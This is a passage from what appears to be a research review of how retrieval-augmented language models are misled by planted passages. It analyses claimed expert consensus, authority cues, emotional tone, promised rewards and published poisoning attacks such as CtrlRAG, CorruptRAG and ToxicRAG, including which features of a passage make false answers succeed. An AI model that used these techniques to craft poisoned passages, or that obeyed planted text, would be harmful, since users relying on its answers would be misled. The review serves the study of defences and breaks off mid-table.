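Every reader model made more mistakes when the user's passage was false than when the retrieved one was. Order mattered for Vicuna, whose gap shrank from 23.1 points to 1.5 when the user's passage came first, although the researchers conclude that order isn't an important factor. The other models' gaps stayed between about 5 and 13 points. These are old models, but Llama3-8B showed a similar gap, with 21.5% errors when the user's passage was false and 6.1% when the retrieved one was.

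The study tested whether it mattered who supplied a passage, and neither passage claimed that anyone agreed with it. Models usually favored a true passage from the user over a false retrieved one. A claim of agreement may also influence models less when it comes from a web page than from the user, so figures such as the 36.5% for nine experts on BoolQ may overstate the effect of the same sentence in a planted passage. However, most users don't supply a passage of their own, so the false passage would usually compete only with other retrieved text.

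### Agreement claimed inside a passage

A direct test would compare two versions of a retrieved passage that differ only in a sentence claiming that others agree. None of the experiments above did this. The BoolQ test is similar in that it sets the claim against a passage containing evidence, but the claim comes from the user, not a retrieved passage. The dialogues in the two conformity studies are less similar, because each participant speaks separately and the models see the wrong answer several times.

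Some experiments put signs of support in the text a model uses as evidence. Schuster and colleagues named two accounts above a single table, which is probably the closest test of agreement without repetition, and found a small effect. Wan, Wallace and Klein added scientific references to paragraphs, but this didn't make the paragraphs more convincing to the models.

The apparent authority of a document's publisher has a larger effect on some research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents that supported false conclusions, each attributed to an institution of high, medium or low authority. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the institution had high authority and in 46.2% when it had low authority. Planting more documents did not consistently increase the rate. This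 is good evidence that signs of authority in retrieved text can influence agents. But a language model wrote a separate document for each institution, so other differences in the writing may have contributed. The documents also varied the publisher's standing, not the number of people said to agree.

How much a scholarly appearance misleads a model seems to depend on the question. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) compared false passages in six styles. Passages written as encyclopedia entries or scientific references were more misleading on questions about a single fact, while those written as news reports or in confident language were more misleading on questions that required combining facts.

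Claiming that others agree plausibly makes a planted passage more persuasive, but the size of this effect in a RAG system is uncertain. ToxicRAG, a published attack, includes such claims in its planted passages.

### When deference is reasonable

The models' behaviour is defensible, because someone who can't investigate a medical question should usually accept what doctors agree on, and a model that ignored expert agreement would often be wrong. In the experiment by Mammen and colleagues, a physician's correct suggestion raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 38.1 points. *AuthorityBench* (2026) found that filtering retrieved documents by the authority of their sources made a RAG system's answers much more accurate.

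The experiments also make deference look worse than it would normally be. Bajaj and Tiganj's experts were right only half the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Tang and Lin's specialist always contradicted the model, so it was wrong whenever the model had been right. If a is the share of initial answers that are correct, such disagreement improves accuracy only when

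b / h > a / (1 − a)

where b is the rate at which the model changes its wrong answers and h the rate at which it changes its correct ones. A model that starts at 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as willing to change a wrong answer as a correct one. That is a demanding standard, and real specialists would not oppose correct answers so consistently.

People have similar difficulties. *Label Over Logic?* reports that information about a source biased people's judgments of fallacies more than it biased language models'.

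But a sentence saying that experts agree is much weaker evidence than the agreement itself, because anyone can write it. Suppose that a fraction f of authors would claim that nine experts agree regardless of what the experts thought, while the rest would claim it only if it were true. With two possible answers, the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by

(f + (1 − f) p₁) / (f + (1 − f) p₀)

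Here p₁ is the probability that all nine experts would support the answer if it were correct, and p₀ is the probability if it were wrong. For independent experts who are each right 70% of the time, p₁ is 0.7⁹, or about 0.04, and p₀ is 0.3⁹, or about 0.00002. If no author ever invents agreement, a claim that all nine agree multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by about 2,050. If one author in a hundred would invent it, the factor falls to about 5.

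These numbers are only illustrative, but invented or misused authority is common in practice. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) found appeals to authority in 50.2% of the misinformation claims it labelled. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-4, now an old model, answered a historical question correctly and rejected a false claim about it, then accepted the claim when the other party cited an invented foundation and an invented endorsement from Harvard. GPT-4's mistake was to believe that both were real, since trusting a real institution would have been sensible.

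A reader often can't check a claim that others agree from the passage alone, and seeing the passage may make its source harder to judge. In *AuthorityBench*, models ranked websites by authority less accurately when they also saw the text of the page. This suggests that a system should use outside information to establish who published a passage, rather than rely on what the passage says about its own support.

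Simply telling a model to reconsider may not help either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) took medical questions on which several AI assistants had all given the same answer, then retrieved documents that might challenge it. Telling the assistants to re-examine their answer without these documents changed none of the answers. With the documents, they abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of their correct ones. In the tramway example, a reader would likewise need the museum's page or the 1931 newspapers to find out that the historians' agreement was invented.

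## Emotional wording and promised rewards

Emotional wording adds no evidence for a claim, whereas a statement that historians agree on it would be evidence if it were true. A page that calls it heartbreaking that people have forgotten that the Varnholt tramway opened in 1947 supports the date no better than a page that just states it, and neither does a page that promises a reward for repeating the date. If such wording makes a reader more likely to answer 1947, that is a weakness in the reader, not a reasonable response to evidence.

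Experiments on emotion in language models measure several different things. A user can make an emotional appeal, such as saying that their job depends on the answer. A user can also mention a mood, such as anger or sadness, without asking for anything extra. A retrieved passage can have an emotional tone, which is the relevant case for ordinary poisoned passages. An attacker can also try to make the system's answer emotional, which is one aim of the published attack CtrlRAG. Such an answer could be hostile or alarming without containing a false statement.

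Most of the evidence on emotional wording comes from users' prompts. Such wording usually favours no particular answer, so experiments measure whether it changes the model's accuracy. A planted passage argues for one false answer, and emotional wording helps the attacker only if it makes the model reading the passage give that answer more often. A finding that emotional prompts barely change accuracy therefore doesn't show that emotional passages are harmless.

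### Appeals to the model

Several later experiments respond to EmotionPrompt, a method that Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation and added them to the end of ordinary prompts. One said that the task was very important to the user's career. Others encouraged the model to believe in its abilities or told it to take another look at its answer, though this last request is hardly emotional.

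They tested six models on 24 fairly simple language tasks and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and reported relative improvements of 8.00% and 115%. The effect is much smaller in the underlying scores. The table gives accuracy on the simpler tasks for human-written prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Average over the eleven sentences | Best sentence |
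|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 25.3% | 22.9% | 25.5% |
| Vicuna | 44.9% | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| BLOOM | 50.3% | 46.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 | 33.5% | 36.0% | 39.5% |
| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| All six | 51.7% | 52.0% | 55.2% |

Adding one of the sentences raised accuracy by a third of a percentage point on average. Three models improved and three, including GPT-4, got worse. The last column looks better because it uses whichever sentence scored highest. Picking the best sentence after seeing the scores raises the result even if no sentence has any effect. If eleven useless sentences gave scores that varied by chance around the ordinary score, with a standard deviation of σ, the highest would be about 1.6σ above it on average.

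Both headline figures seem to depend on this choice. The 8.00% matches the average relative gain from the best sentence across the four versions of the simpler test. The 115% matches the average of two gains on BIG-Bench. The best sentence raised the score from 10.16 to 11.92 (17%) with human-written prompts, and from 2.39 to 7.47 (213%) with automatically generated ones. On this scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, so the second gain is large mainly because the starting score was close to zero. Averaged over all eleven sentences, the score with human-written prompts rose only from 10.16 to 10.61.

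Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings by 10.9% on average. This is better evidence for the method, but it concerns the quality of longer writing and doesn't show that an emotional sentence can lead a model to accept a false claim.

### A user's mood

More recent experiments have found small effects on accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a short sentence to put before each question, expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. The sentence could be rude or desperate, but it could not change the question's facts or difficulty. They compared three models' accuracy with and without these sentences on six benchmarks covering arithmetic, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

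Most of the changes were close to zero, and no emotion consistently helped or hurt. Accuracy hardly changed on arithmetic and medical questions, and changed somewhat more, though still modestly, on BoolQ. The effects varied most on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

Zhao and colleagues also compared adding an emotional sentence to arithmetic questions with paraphrasing the questions. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six emotions.

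| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence before the question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 94.6–95.4% | 88.4–93.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9–94.9% | 87.0–92.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.6–95.1% | 87.2–93.3% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.7–94.2% | 86.7–92.7% |

Paraphrasing did more damage than the emotional sentence for every model. Rewriting a passage in an angry tone also paraphrases it, because the words and sentence structure change. An experimenter who finds that the angry version leads to different answers should therefore test a neutral rewrite before attributing the difference to anger.

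Stronger emotion changed accuracy only modestly, and not always in the same direction, when Zhao and colleagues had the user say they were afraid, very afraid or extremely afraid in medical questions, and varied the other emotions in the same way. Who wrote the sentences also made little difference. Four graduate students wrote emotional sentences for 250 of the medical questions, and on the 219 that the experimenters could score, Qwen3 did about as well with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's.

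Averages can hide effects on individual questions. Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose an emotion for each question, using a record of which emotions had led the language model to correct answers on other questions. On the five benchmarks tested, this method did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions. The best single emotion would also beat that average, so this is a weak test. If the gains are real, an attacker might find a tone that works on a particular question, but only after testing many versions on the same or a similar model.

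Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, came closer to testing whether emotion makes a model accept a falsehood. Their factual questions came from a benchmark on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. In their example, the user asks which element is missing from a list of the elements in sodium bicarbonate and wrongly guesses nitrogen. They added sentences expressing anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement to the questions, then gave them to GPT-4o mini. People wrote some of the added sentences, and GPT-4o mini wrote the others.

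Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its original level in every condition. Encouragement written by people produced the largest change, raising accuracy from 91% to 93%. Patel and colleagues describe all the changes as under 2%, although this one is 2.2% in relative terms. Angry sentences lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and most are probably too small to matter.

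Patel and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini whether its feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems was more positive with or without the emotional sentence. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Encouragement written by the model scored 0.73 on mathematics, while insecurity scored 0.27. They conclude that positive emotions make the model more sycophantic, but encouragement written by people scored below 0.5 on both mathematics and poems, which doesn't fit that conclusion. Positive feedback also differs from agreement with a false statement. In addition, the same model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers.

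The most recent of these experiments found larger effects on some tasks. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a sad, angry, happy or desperate message before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks, producing 13,312 emotional versions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size, along with two further-trained versions of each. The table shows some of the results for the original models.

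| Test | Llama, no emotion | Llama, emotional | DeepSeek, no emotion | DeepSeek, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 43% | 29% | 51% | 45% |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 69% | 65% | 49% | 45% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 55% | 83% | 77% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 72% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| Honesty under pressure | 36% | 47% | 62% | 71% |

The fall in medical reasoning may partly reflect how Llama responded to distressed users. Shi and colleagues found that it sometimes directed them to crisis support instead of answering the question. This may be a fault, but it isn't the same as accepting a false claim. A desperate tone in a retrieved web page might not have the same effect, because it wouldn't suggest that the user was in danger.

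The last row measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to do so. Emotional messages made both models and all four further-trained versions more honest by this measure. All six also became slightly less likely to agree with a user's stated opinion, although they still agreed in the great majority of cases. Emotional messages therefore didn't make these models generally more compliant.

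The position of the emotional message also mattered. In one of the further-trained versions of Llama, honesty rose by 37 percentage points and arithmetic accuracy fell by 7 when the message came after the question. When it came before, honesty rose by 12 points and accuracy fell by 3. All the models were small, so these figures are weak evidence about the larger models that run most search assistants.

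### Emotional passages

A model usually has less reason to respond to the mood of a web page than to its user's mood. In the experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, models also gave more weight to a passage from the user than to a retrieved one. The results for user prompts may therefore not apply to retrieved passages, and the experiments on those passages deserve more attention, although there are fewer of them.

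In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) classified 10 million web documents to estimate how often a system would encounter emotional text. Most were neutral or happy, but a substantial minority expressed other emotions. The researchers then built a set of 14,400 factual questions about short passages from old books, divided equally among nine tones, one of them neutral. A passage qualified if three language models agreed on its main emotion. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly and the average length of the passages. The last column shows the share of sampled questions for which most human annotators gave the expected answer.

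| Tone of passage | Llama correct | Average length in words | Humans matched the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48% | 177 | 47% |
| Excitement | 39% | 59 | 47% |
| Sarcasm | 39% | 51 | 40% |
| Disgust | 38% | 44 | 41% |
| Happiness | 36% | 77 | 42% |
| Surprise | 36% | 48 | 39% |
| Sadness | 34% | 70 | 45% |
| Fear | 34% | 57 | 49% |
| Anger | 31% | 49 | 37% |

The model did best on neutral passages and worst on angry ones, with a gap of 17 percentage points. But the passages and questions differed between emotions, and the neutral passages were two to four times as long as the others. People also found the questions about angry passages harder than those about neutral ones, which may account for much of the gap. The results for fear more strongly suggest that emotional wording affects the model, since people did as well on fearful passages as on neutral ones while the model did much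 worse.

Reichman and colleagues propose that tone changes how the model distributes its attention, the weights that determine how much each word influences the processing of the others. They found that a simple statistical model using only attention patterns would rank a correct answer above an incorrect one about 75% of the time. Another used attention patterns to identify a passage's emotion with 86% accuracy. These findings are correlations, and attention patterns can also depend on a passage's length and sentence structure, so the findings don't establish that emotion caused the errors.

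Even if emotion did cause the errors, this would not obviously help an attacker. All the passages contained the correct answer, and the model erred by failing to find it. A model that misses answers in emotional text would also be more likely to miss the false date in an emotional page about the tramway. An attacker would benefit only if the genuine passages were emotional and the planted one was neutral.

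A fairer comparison uses the same passage in two tones. *Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024) used five language models to rewrite Wikipedia passages retrieved for Natural Questions in eleven tones, including anger, fear, happiness and sarcasm. People rated the rewrites 3.22 out of 5 on average for how clearly they conveyed the intended emotion, so many were probably not very emotional. The researchers tested only the sarcastic passages on question answering.

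They made two kinds of sarcastic passage. For the first, a model changed the tone but kept the facts. For the second, a model altered the facts, including the correct answer if the passage contained it, and then made the passage sarcastic. Each of four readers received ten passages per question. The table shows how often the readers answered correctly from the original passages with an ordinary prompt, and by how many percentage points the sarcastic passages changed that rate.

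| Reader | Correct with original passages | Change, all sarcastic but true | Change, false sarcastic passages placed before true ones | Change, false sarcastic passages added to the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.6% | −0.2 | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Llama2-70B | 50.9% | −2.0 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-8B | 46.3% | 0.0 | −5.9 | −5.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 46.4% | +0.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 |

Making every passage sarcastic barely affected accuracy, with changes from a loss of 2.0 percentage points to a gain of 0.6. The false sarcastic passages lowered it by 2.0 to 5.9 points. These results suggest that the false content did more harm than the tone, but they don't show whether sarcasm made the falsehoods more or less convincing. To find out, the experimenters would also have had to add the same false passages in a neutral tone. The quantity of interest is

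P(false answer | emotional false passage) − P(false answer | neutral false passage)

and the experiment measured neither term directly. It counted correct answers, and a wrong answer could be the planted one or some other mistake.

The order of the passages had a clearer effect than their tone in this experiment. When the false sarcastic passage came after the true one, Llama2-7B answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, almost the same as with the original passages. When the false passage came first, it answered 41.4% correctly. An attacker usually can't control the order, because the retriever sets it.

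The sarcastic passages made up about 4.5% of the enlarged corpus, but one of them ranked first for 9.7% to 16.2% of the questions, depending on the retriever. A passage can therefore still reach the top results after a marked change in tone. The figures don't show that retrievers favour sarcasm, because the experimenters made these passages from texts that already ranked highly for questions in the test, while most of the corpus concerned other subjects. The passages were also written by language models, and some retrievers favour machine-written text.

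A follow-up, *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), comes closest to holding the content constant. It used a language model to rewrite the retrieved passages in a neutral tone before four models read them. Rewriting raised average accuracy by 2.8 percentage points when all the passages were true, but changed it by less than half a point when some were false and sarcastic. This suggests that sarcasm had not made the false passages much more persuasive.

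But this average hides large differences between models. Where false passages came before true ones, removing the sarcasm raised Llama2-70B's accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered Llama2-7B's by 3.1. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the prompt told the models to consider the intent behind each passage and labelled the sarcastic ones. Sarcasm might therefore have served as a warning, which was lost when the sarcasm was removed. Attackers are also unlikely to use sarcasm, since it often signals that the writer means the opposite. Fear or outrage would be a more natural choice, but these experiments didn't test how either affected the answers.

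Earlier research offers little evidence about other tones. Wan, Wallace and Klein found a small effect of positive sentiment, but this was a correlation across real web pages, and the measure doesn't distinguish fear from anger.

### Emotional persuasion in conversation

Some experiments test persuasion directly by giving a model messages that argue for a false answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), six models first answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a statement was hateful. The experimenters then sent up to four such messages and asked the question again after each one. GPT-4o wrote the messages, using repetition, logical argument, claims of credibility or emotional appeals.

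They call a model's resistance *robustness*:

Robustness = 100 − M

M is the percentage of all questions that the model first answered correctly and then got wrong within four messages. For general facts, robustness was 84.0 for GPT-4o-mini, 45.3 for Llama 3.3-70B and 4.3 for Llama 3.2-3B. For medical questions, it was lower for all three, at 42.9, 12.7 and 1.5.

This measure can overstate a weak model's robustness, because questions that the model gets wrong at the start can't lower its score. A model that first answered only 60% of the questions correctly would score at least 40 even if it then changed every correct answer to a wrong one. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that Qwen2.5-7B was more robust on average than the much larger Qwen2.5-72B.

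The scores also average all four kinds of message, so they measure how easily argument in general could sway a model, not how much emotion contributed. The experimenters tested tone more directly by having GPT-4o reword each message more politely and comparing these versions with the originals. A higher figure in the table means the messages were less persuasive.

| Model | General facts, original | General facts, polite | Medical, original | Medical, polite |
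|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 79.6 | 42.9 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 42.4 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.7 | 60.8 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 60.2 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 21.7 | 4.7 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 23.5 | 1.5 | 11.8 |

Polite wording made the messages less persuasive to the two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B, but more persuasive to GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B. If the difference comes from tone, no single tone would work best on every model. But paraphrasing can itself weaken or clarify an argument, and the study did not test a neutral paraphrase for comparison.

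A human annotator checked the emotional messages for 30 questions and found all of them acceptable overall, but noticed that some of the appeals were off topic. Huang and colleagues reasonably infer that this would make the messages less persuasive, so better-written appeals might have more effect.

A persuader in a conversation can also try repeatedly, whereas a retrieved passage is usually read only once. GPT-4o-mini took several turns on average to change an answer about general facts, while Llama 3.2-3B made 82.5% of its changes after the first message. An attacker who plants a passage would therefore lose much of the effect of sustained persuasion on a model like GPT-4o-mini, unless the system ran further searches and retrieved the passage again.

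### Tips and threats

Users have also tried offering models money for good answers or threatening them over bad ones. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested both in *Prompting Science Report 3*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Neither tips nor threats had a general effect on accuracy, but accuracy on some individual questions changed a great deal.

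Large changes on single questions are hard to interpret because a model can give different answers each time it is asked. Suppose an experimenter asks a question n times with the offer and n times without it, and the offer has no effect. If the model's true chance of answering correctly is p, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 25, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 14 percentage points. On roughly one such question in twenty, the rates would differ by more than 28 points by chance alone. To show that an offer worked on a particular question, an experimenter would have to repeat the test on that question with fresh runs.

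Some of EmotionPrompt's eleven sentences resemble incentives because they link effort to success or outstanding achievement. The average change across all eleven was small, which is consistent with the Wharton result, but that average also includes sentences that make other kinds of appeal.

Offering a tip in a user prompt is also unlikely to help much, because developers already train models to answer correctly and the offer adds no information that would help answer the question. At most, it might lead the model to reason for longer or check its work, as some of the EmotionPrompt sentences explicitly asked.

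### A reward offered in a passage

Users normally offer a tip for a correct answer, whereas an attacker's planted page would offer one for a specific answer, such as 1947. If a model tried harder to earn a tip for correctness, it might examine the evidence more carefully and reject the planted date. Tests of tips for correct answers therefore don't measure the effect an attacker wants.

As evidence, an offer to reward people for repeating a claim is worthless or slightly worse. In a case with only two possible dates, the offer multiplies the odds of 1947 by

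P(offer | 1947 is correct) / P(offer | 1931 is correct)

If authors are equally likely to make the offer whether or not the date is right, this factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. But someone with good evidence has less need to pay people to repeat a claim. If 1% of authors with a true date and 3% of those with a false one would make the offer, the factor is 1/3, and a careful reader should trust the date less after seeing it. These percentages are invented, but a factor below 1 seems plausible.

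An offer to pay anyone who disproves a claim is some evidence that the author is confident in it, since an author who expected to lose the money would be less likely to make the offer. On a web page this evidence is weak, because an attacker can promise money without intending to pay, and a reader can't tell from the text whether anyone has tried to collect.

A reward for repeating a claim is not evidence for it, so the offer could influence a language model only in some other way. The model would have to treat the offer as addressed to itself rather than to human visitors to the site, connect the reward with giving the attacker's answer, and change its answer because of the offer, even though it has no use for money. It might still do this by imitating human writing in which people respond to incentives, or by taking the offer as a sign of what it is expected to do.

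A passage that promises the model a reward for answering 1947 is a form of indirect prompt injection, because it includes an instruction to give that answer. Planted instructions often succeeded in tests by Zou and colleagues, so the passage might work just as often without the promised reward.

None of the experiments described here changed only the reward, or only the emotional wording, in a false passage. To test a reward, an experimenter could plant the same false claim and instruction with the offer, without it, and with an irrelevant sentence of equal length in its place. A test of emotional wording should include several neutral rewrites, since paraphrasing alone can change a model's answers. Each version would need to appear in the same position beside the same genuine passages, and the experimenter would count how often the reader endorsed the planted answer.

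## What published poisoning attacks add to a false passage

People who design poisoning attacks usually change several features of the planted passage at once and compare the whole attack with earlier ones. If the new attack does better, a cue such as repetition or emotional language may be responsible, but the cause could also be a higher retrieval rank, a shortage of genuine passages that contradict the false one, or a plainer statement of the false answer. Several papers include enough detail to separate some of these causes.

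### Several passages that agree

*CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea behind PoisonedRAG. A language model writes five passages that support the same false answer, and together they can fill all five places in the reader's context. *CtrlRAG* adds feedback from the target system. Many systems show users the sources behind an answer, so an attacker can see whether the system retrieved a planted passage and revise the passage to rank higher.

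The tests covered five readers and 50 questions from each of three datasets. An attack counted as a success only if the answer contained the target string and a language model judged that it endorsed the false claim. With five planted passages each, CtrlRAG succeeded on 48% to 92% of questions and PoisonedRAG on 36% to 84%, depending on the reader and dataset. The table shows the share of the five retrieval places that planted passages took, and the success rates for two of the readers.

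| Questions | Attack | Places taken | Success, GPT-4o | Success, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| MS MARCO | CtrlRAG | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| Natural Questions | CtrlRAG | 92% | 76% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 97% | 38% | 36% |
| HotpotQA | CtrlRAG | 90% | 80% | 68% |

CtrlRAG's passages took more of the places in the retrieved results on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which may explain part of its advantage. On HotpotQA they took fewer but still misled GPT-4o about twice as often, so the text of the passages must have mattered.

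Sui and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the first drafts of the passages directly, without a retriever. CtrlRAG's drafts produced the false answer on 96% of questions and PoisonedRAG's on 68%. PoisonedRAG failed on 4% of questions because GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge, on 10% because the model asked to write the false passage had refused, and on 18% because that model had added a disclaimer about accuracy. The refusals and disclaimers add up to 28% of questions, the same as the gap between the two attacks. CtrlRAG's drafts apparently did better because they stated the false answer without a disclaimer. A preference for machine-written or repeated text can't explain the gap, since both attacks used machine-written passages that agreed with each other.

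CtrlRAG's success also depended heavily on the lack of genuine passages. Its success rate fell from 90% to 40% when the retriever returned ten passages instead of five, which left room for genuine ones beside the five planted ones. The planted passages were probably still the largest group that agreed on an answer, so that advantage was often not enough to mislead GPT-4o.

### A passage that calls the true answer outdated

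An attacker who can plant only one passage usually can't outnumber the genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for this situation. The planted passage describes the true answer as outdated and the false answer as current. One version states this bluntly, and in the other a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose.

They tested four GPT models on 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, with five retrieved passages per question, and averaged the results over ten runs. The blunt version succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, the rewritten version on 85% to 97%, and a single PoisonedRAG passage on 52% to 83%. The table shows results on Natural Questions, and its last column covers tests in which the experimenters supplied additional correct passages.

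| Planted passage | Retrieved | Success, GPT-4o | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, GPT-4o-mini with correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 52% | 69% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG, blunt | 98% | 89% | 97% | 80% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 98% | 85% | 95% | 81% |

The retriever returned all three kinds of passage almost every time, so CorruptRAG's advantage came from how the reader model used them. In the last column, correct passages prevented about four-fifths of PoisonedRAG's successes but less than a fifth of CorruptRAG's. This difference is the best evidence in any of these papers that a cue makes a false claim more effective.

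A plain false passage conflicts with the genuine ones and gives no reason to prefer it. CorruptRAG's passage offers an explanation for the conflict, and this kind of explanation is sometimes correct. Suppose someone asks who directs the museum in Varnholt. Three older pages name one person, and a newer page reports that she has retired and names her successor. The reader should believe the newer page, because the older ones would name the former director whether or not she had retired. Each older page multiplies the odds that the director has changed by

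P(page names the former director | she has since retired) / P(page names the former director | she has not)

which is close to 1 for a page from before her retirement. If the three pages were instead independent evidence about a fixed fact, each right 70% of the time, they would divide the odds of a competing answer by (7/3)³, or about 12.7.

The year the tramway opened is fixed, so the true answer can't become outdated. New records could show that 1931 was always wrong, but a bare claim to be current isn't evidence of that. A careful reader would therefore treat this question differently from one whose answer can change. The results combine both kinds of question, so it's unclear how often the readers failed to make this distinction.

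Zhang and colleagues also deleted four key words one at a time, and the attack still worked, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. They didn't test the passage with only the claim that the true answer is outdated removed, so they didn't measure that claim's effect directly. Reordering the parts of the blunt passage, with no other changes, lowered its success rate from 97% to 78%. The retriever returned it just as often, so some of its success came from how it was presented.

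The blunt version is close to an instruction, since it tells the reader which sources to discount. Zhang and colleagues argue that it isn't one, because a detector that caught 95% of passages with explicit instructions caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's. But the detector's failure to recognise most of these passages as instructions doesn't show how the reader treated them.

### Invented events and a claimed consensus

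*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, plants a single passage that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and says that several institutions now endorse the false one. In one example, the passage claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected a film's cast list and that several film archives accepted the change. The invented events make the story more plausible when the fact itself can't have changed, as with the tramway's opening year.

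The experimenters compared five attacks with one planted passage per question, on 100 questions from each dataset. They used four open-weight readers with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Across the four, ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS MARCO items. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, and its last column shows how often a planted passage ranked first.

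| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Planted passage ranked first, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 32% | 27% | 37% | 90% |
| CorruptRAG, blunt | 47% | 43% | 28% | 85% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73% | 63% | 58% | 74% |
| AuthChain | 83% | 69% | 53% | 65% |
| ToxicRAG | 88% | 80% | 62% | 47% |

On Natural Questions, the attacks that succeeded more often ranked first less often, so a higher rank doesn't explain the differences in success. The ranking figures are imprecise, however, because they count any planted passage, including one written for a different question. The corpus held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so almost half of the retrieved passages were planted, and many of those probably had nothing to do with the question.

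How much the claimed agreement contributed is less clear. The experimenters varied the number of institutions from 5 to 25, and the success rate changed little. They suggest that the effect had already levelled off, but they didn't test a passage with no institutions. Claimed agreement might therefore account for much of the success or none of it. The attack's passages also differed from those of rival attacks in length and in how many times a language model had worked on them. Revision seems to have mattered little, since passages the model had not revised did nearly as well.

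ToxicRAG's lead over its strongest rival was 5 to 9 percentage points on Natural Questions, 7 to 11 on HotpotQA and 0 to 4 on MS MARCO. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may have faced different sets of questions. For two success rates around 85%, each from 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so some of these leads could be due to chance. When the experimenters compared retrievers, they reported a 71% success rate for what seems to be the same setup that gave 88% in the main test. That 17-point gap is larger than any of the leads, and probably too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone.

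### True passages that cover one side

A planted passage can mislead without making a false claim. Suppose someone asks whether Varnholt should reopen its tramway, and an attacker has planted five accurate pages about lower traffic and cleaner air that don't mention the cost. Wu and Saxena (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, using a language model to write passages that were meant to be factually correct but consistently favoured one side.

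They measured a change in stance instead of counting false answers. For each question, they took passages with different viewpoints, converted them to embedding vectors and found the direction u along which the vectors varied most. The *polarization score* of a text d is its position along that direction:

PS(d) = u · E(d)

Here E(d) is the text's embedding vector. The direction should separate support from opposition. On 50 questions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.896 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition. An attack's shift is the absolute difference between the scores of the answers with and without the attack.

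The main test used 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, with five passages retrieved per question. The table shows results for attacks in one of the two directions. Wu and Saxena express each shift as a percentage of the average size of the scores without an attack.

| Planted passages | Places held by planted passages | Places held by relevant genuine passages | Shift, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Shift, GPT-4.1 |
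|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64% | – | – |
| 1 | 19% | 54% | 67% | 40% |
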